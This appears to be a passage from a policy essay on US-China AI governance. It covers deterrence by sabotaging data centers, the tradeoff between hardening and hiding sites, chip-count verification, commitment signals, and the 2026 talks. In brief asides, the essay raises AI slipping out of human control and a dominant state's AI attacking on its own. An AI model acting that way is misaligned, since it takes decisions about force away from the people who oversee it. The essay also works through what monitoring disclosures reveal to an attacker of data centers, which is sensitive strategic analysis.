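| Visible and exposed | 90% | 100% | No feared programme and no strikes |
| Visible and partly hardened | 90% | 35% | The programme goes ahead and the rival always strikes |
| Visible and heavily hardened | 90% | 20% | The programme goes ahead and the rival tolerates it |
| Hidden and exposed | 30% | 100% | The rival strikes in 84% of plays, often without cause |
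| Hidden and heavily hardened | 30% | 20% | The programme goes ahead and the rival tolerates it |

If the investing state stays visible and exposed to sabotage, peace holds, as MAIM predicts, and the power shift its rival fears does not happen. Heavy hardening also prevents strikes, but it leaves the rival 60 worse off. The investing state gains 90 before paying for the defenses, so it has a strong incentive to harden if it can finish the work safely.

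Hardening a site is dangerous while the work is under way. The site may pass through a partly hardened stage, when its defenses are strong enough to encourage the programme but too weak to discourage an attack. A rival that sees the work may also decide to strike before it is complete. The risk is lower if the owner builds in the protection from the start, before the rival fears the programme.

In this game, hiding a heavily hardened site brings no further benefit, and hiding a site without enough hardening leads the rival to attack on suspicion. A state might instead hide only backup copies of its models, but its rival might then suspect that it was hiding computers as well.

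Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM should oppose the highest level of security, because weaker defenses would let rivals see more and use cyberattacks instead of missiles. But criminals and terrorists could exploit the same weaknesses as a responsible foreign government, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want to keep dangerous AI out of terrorists' hands. Yet stronger security could leave a frightened rival with only missiles, a risk that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe.

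Where to build data centers also depends on the strategy. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM build them in remote places, so that sabotage would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war. Mueller mentions the opposite, placing likely targets near civilians, as a way to make a threat of retaliation more credible, since an attack would look more likely to escalate. This would endanger people to protect computers, and would be reckless if the rival attacked anyway.

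For most owners, the best compromise is to leave the data center visible, build it away from towns and critical infrastructure, and secure its models against theft. Mueller also recommends getting better at identifying attackers, which would support threats of retaliation without making the data center harder to see. A government should be much more cautious about fortifying a site against missiles when a rival already fears what the site will be used for, because the construction could prompt an attack.

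## Monitoring that reassures without exposing targets

A state that leaves its data centers visible still has to decide what else to show. The table below compares six kinds of disclosure, assuming an attacker already has satellite images and public records.

| Disclosure | What it settles for a worried rival | What it adds for an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of chips | How large the programme could be and how fast it is growing | No addresses, but a check on whether the known sites are the whole programme |
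| Site locations | Which sites to watch, with any undeclared site counting as a violation | Little about large campuses, a great deal about small or hidden sites |
| Power use | Whether the declared work accounts for the chips' activity | When a large training run is under way |
| Records of computation | Whether the declared runs took place and obeyed the rules | Which sites matter most and, if the records leak, methods worth stealing |
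| On-site inspection | Whether the chips match the register and the sensors work | Layout, guards, spare equipment and other details that satellites miss |
| Model evaluations | What the tested model can do, though a better one may exist | Nothing about buildings, but a sign of how soon it would have to strike |

Totals and evaluations are the best options because they reveal a lot about the programme and little about the buildings. But an attacker can combine disclosures with what it already knows. If it has mapped sites that hold 950,000 chips and trusts a reported total of a million, it can infer that 50,000 are at sites it hasn't mapped. If the total matches its map, it learns that there is no hidden reserve, which was enough to make a strike worthwhile in one version of Case 2.

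Delaying monitoring data can reduce the danger of a strike. Live power readings would show a rival when a training run had begun, and so when a strike would interrupt it. Readings that arrive a month late would not reveal this in time, but they would also give the rival a month less warning.

### Counting chips without mapping the sites

A rival will believe a national total only if someone can check it, and checking tends to reveal locations. Inspectors who ask to see 300 random chips out of a million can catch a large diversion. But if the chips were split equally among 50 sites, the sample would have about a 90% chance of including a chip from every site, which would reveal all 50 locations. Inspectors who visited a few whole sites instead would learn fewer locations but be much less likely to catch a violation. If one site were breaking the rules, inspectors who chose five of the 50 would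 have a 10% chance of picking it.

The owner could instead bring the selected chips to the inspectors. States could start doing this fairly soon, but each chip would need an identity that is hard to copy, or an owner could present the same chip twice. A state could also unplug a chip in a secret data center and deliver it like any other. The count would be correct, but the rival would still know nothing about the secret site or what was happening there. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes special hardware that would monitor chips closely without revealing their exact positions, which might solve this problem if states could trust it.

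### Showing that a rule was kept

A state could also prove that it had kept a rule without revealing what it had computed. In the guarded computing clusters that Baker and colleagues propose, the inspecting side would receive little more than a pass or a fail. The state must first agree to a testable rule. "No training run above 10²⁶ operations at the declared sites" might qualify, but "no dangerous AI" does not. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how to turn broad aims into testable claims. It discusses methods based on proofs, oversight and infrastructure, and says that they vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

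Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot if inspectors may ask unlimited questions. Twenty such answers are enough to single out one possibility in a million, so the two states would have to agree on the questions in advance.

Responding to a failed test is harder. If 50 sites each take a monthly test that fails innocent sites 1% of the time, there will be about six false alarms a year. The owner can clear each one only by repeating the test or by showing some of the work it wanted to hide, and a rival told only that a site failed may assume a violation. Proofs therefore protect secrets best when every site passes. The states would need to agree on a sequence of further checks, ending with a site visit.

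Third-party inspectors could carry out those checks and report only their verdict. That would give an attacker less information than the International Atomic Energy Agency's regular reports on Iran, which described the plants and the material in them. The inspectors would need to understand advanced chips, answer to neither government, and work for an organization that both states trusted. States would have to create that organization, and many of the people with the right skills work for American or Chinese companies.

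Neutral inspectors can be compromised or ignored, as they were in Iraq. The CIA infiltrated the inspection teams in the 1990s, and the United States invaded in 2003 even though inspectors had found no revived weapons programme. A suspicious government could dismiss a verdict even more easily if it came without the supporting evidence.

### Separating training from military computing

Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap*, think that an agreement not to build superintelligence could largely escape the transparency-security tradeoff. They accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, for the reasons Vaynman and Volpe gave, but they expect a superintelligence project to be different. It would need the very largest data centers, which can be told apart from most civilian ones, and nothing in the economy would depend on it until it succeeded. Inspectors could examine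 the project without seeing much else, especially if its training clusters did not share a site with computers that run military AI.

The armed forces would have to run their AI elsewhere, which is much easier to arrange before anyone builds the sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the time needed at one or two years.

Separation keeps military secrets from inspectors, but the military could still obtain a trained model, since a copy fits on a portable drive. Katzke and Futerman also concede that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or if better algorithms made training runs much smaller. McCandlish's figures for Anthropic's 2026 models suggest that the second change is already happening.

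They argue for tolerating imperfect verification because they see a race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (These payoffs follow their description of the game. Their printed table, read in the usual order, swaps the last two.) If q is the chance that the other state holds back, the expected payoff is 10q for holding back and 2q + (1 − q) for racing. Holding back is better whenever q is above one in nine, so even poor monitoring might give a state enough confidence to hold back.

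The result is sensitive to the 0 assigned to holding back alone. Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, so a state that held back alone might be at its rival's mercy. If that outcome is worth −100 and the other figures stay the same, a state needs to be about 93% sure that its rival will hold back too. But if a race would also be worth −100, because it would probably end in war or loss of control over the AI, then any confidence at all is enough. The quality of monitoring needed therefore depends on whether leaders think a race would be about as bad as losing one. Katzke and Futerman make a serious argument that it would be, but a government that expects to win will not be convinced and will ask for much better monitoring before it agrees to stop.

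### Opening together, and protecting sites first

Two states could open comparable sites on the same day, so that neither is exposed alone. They could start with one or two sites and add more if nothing goes wrong. This requires no new technology, and India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of nuclear sites for decades. Reciprocity also discourages excessive demands, as it did in the American-Soviet talks on intermediate-range missiles.

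Even with equal access, China might give up more information than it received, because much about American data centers is already public through permits and press coverage. And if full openness would make war worth more to one state than any peaceful division of the benefits, opening up in small steps would only postpone the problem.

Inspecting both sides at once could add a reason to strike first, as with Fearon's two gunslingers. This danger is small as long as a state that loses its data centers can still retaliate with missiles. It grows if armed forces come to depend on those data centers for cyberattacks or defense, because a first strike would weaken the other side's retaliation.

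Before opening its sites, an investing state could also set aside spare cooling equipment and store copies of its models elsewhere. It could then change access codes and guard routines after each visit. Most of these measures use existing technology and make an inspector's knowledge less useful to an attacker.

But protection also makes cheating safer. In the worked game, if the new defenses cause one strike in five to fail, the detection probability that inspections must provide to keep the peace rises from 0.6 to about 0.69. Fortifying a site could also look like preparation for breaking the agreement. An owner would do better to announce the work in advance, limit it to measures against sabotage and small attacks, and let inspectors confirm that nothing larger is under way.

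### Starting before one side is far ahead

All these designs work better if they start early, while a threat or an offer can still stop the investment, as in Case 3. Once the feared model exists, inspectors mainly confirm that the rival has fallen behind.

Chip registers also need to start early, because inspectors can follow a chip from the factory much more easily than they can find one sold years ago. If a country's stock of AI chips doubles every year and the register covers only new chips, seven eighths of the stock will be registered after three years. But each year of delay doubles the number of chips left off the register, and better algorithms keep those old chips useful for longer.

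There are also political reasons to start early. While neither state knows which will lead, each can see openness as insurance. Once one pulls ahead, it has more to lose from accepting limits, and the other has more reason to use what it learns from monitoring for an attack. For the United States and China, part of this opportunity may already have passed. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was probably many years behind in building its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A state that believes it is that far ahead has little reason to give up its lead for an inspection agreement.

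Early monitoring can also expose a target, because an inspector who sees the floor plan of a new site will still remember it when the site is full of chips. Inspectors could avoid this by checking chips at the factory or in a warehouse and inspecting the building later.

### Promises about how a state will use its AI

Even perfect monitoring leaves the commitment problem unsolved, so an agreement that permits any power shift at all needs some promise about use.

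Patell and Guest examine how the United States could make such a promise of restraint believable. They define restraint as deciding not to threaten other countries' survival, even with AI that would make doing so easy. They leave out two other ways to calm a rival: keeping AI capabilities balanced between countries and not building superintelligence at all.

A costly signal works because an insincere government would be unwilling to send it, or because it changes what the government will later want to do. Mobilizing troops in a crisis does both, since it is expensive and also puts the country in a better position to fight. A foreclosure guarantee instead makes it difficult or impossible for the state to carry out the feared threat afterward.

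Two problems weaken the signals. Patell and Guest call one the power-shift problem. A signal has to remain convincing after AI has made its sender much stronger, and a penalty that looks large today may look trivial then. For example, a state with a $30 trillion economy might deposit $1 trillion abroad and agree to forfeit it if it breaks its promise. The deposit would equal about twelve days of national output, but little more than one day if AI made the economy ten times larger. An aggressive government could therefore make the deposit, wait until it was dominant, then break its promise and lose the money.

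The type-shift problem is that a government's intentions can change, whereas standard signaling models assume that a state is either aggressive or restrained and stays that way. Elections and coups bring in new leaders, and the same leaders may want more once more is within reach. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10% chance that any given American government would be aggressive. The rival in the worked game tolerated a buildout if it thought the chance of hostility was below 20%, so it would tolerate this one if only the present government mattered. Over three successive governments, the chance that at least one is aggressive is about 27%, and the rival would strike. Perfect knowledge of the current president's intentions would not help much, because later governments could still be aggressive.

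Public promises have both problems. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a leader who betrayed a foreign adversary to their country's benefit. Foreign governments usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a dominant state could ignore those governments.

Foreclosure guarantees look stronger in principle because they don't rely on anyone's goodwill, but the most ambitious ones depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. Patell and Guest list some measures that need no major breakthrough, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, and using hardware to keep AI from having certain capabilities.

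Monitoring and promises could support each other. A published rule about a model's behavior wouldn't reassure a rival if the armed forces could secretly use another model, so the rival would want inspectors to confirm which model is running. Inspectors who find a military customer at a data center can also interpret that better if the state has said what it will and won't use AI for. Still, a state that had become dominant could expel the inspectors and retrain the model, so these measures would provide time and warning more than a permanent guarantee. That may be enough for a rival that expects to catch up.

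The rival must also promise not to use what it learns from monitoring to attack. It will be most tempted to break that promise soon after the inspectors report, when the information is fresh and the investing state has not yet grown stronger. The information loses value if the investing state keeps moving equipment and changing its security. The investing state has to keep its own promise for much longer.

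Some Americans will object that reassuring an adversary is an undue concession. Patell and Guest answer that the purpose is to protect the United States from a war that would be very damaging even if the country won. They note that during the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a nuclear war.

### Where the US-China talks stand

The talks that followed the Beijing summit of May 2026 have not reached any of this. China announced an AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while the United States at first issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Officials held the first dialogue in September as part of trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). That month, Bessent proposed that each country alert the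 other to AI incidents (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). The negotiators did not discuss American controls on chip exports.

When Xi Jinping visited Washington later in September, the two governments agreed to the alert channel and to a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another session by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* describes a summit without major breakthroughs, though the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Donald Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. In November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release and keep people in command of them (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

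Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterward they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules for AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). In his account of the trip, as AsiaOne reported it, Bessent did not say whether the promised session of the AI dialogue had taken place.

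Neither government has announced monitoring of computing power as a topic. The alert channel could still reduce one danger, because a state whose AI causes an accident abroad could say so before the victim mistakes it for an attack. But two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The pledge on military decisions is a promise about use, but it addresses a different fear from the one that might lead to preventive action, because a human commander could order a dominant state's AI to attack just as easily as the AI could act alone.

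Export controls are a large obstacle to anything more ambitious. A trustworthy count of China's chips would show American officials how well the controls were working and where chips were getting through. Coe and Vaynman count sanctions as a form of conflict, so the count would make China less secure even if nobody considered a strike. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its rules on chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers.

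People outside the talks have asked for much more. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want the US and China to lead other governments in limiting the size of training runs and the research they consider dangerous, with verification central to the plan. According to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for pacing automated AI development. Joint research on verification would be an easier place to start, because neither country would have to reveal where it keeps its chips, and Bucknall and colleagues think such research suits rivals. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
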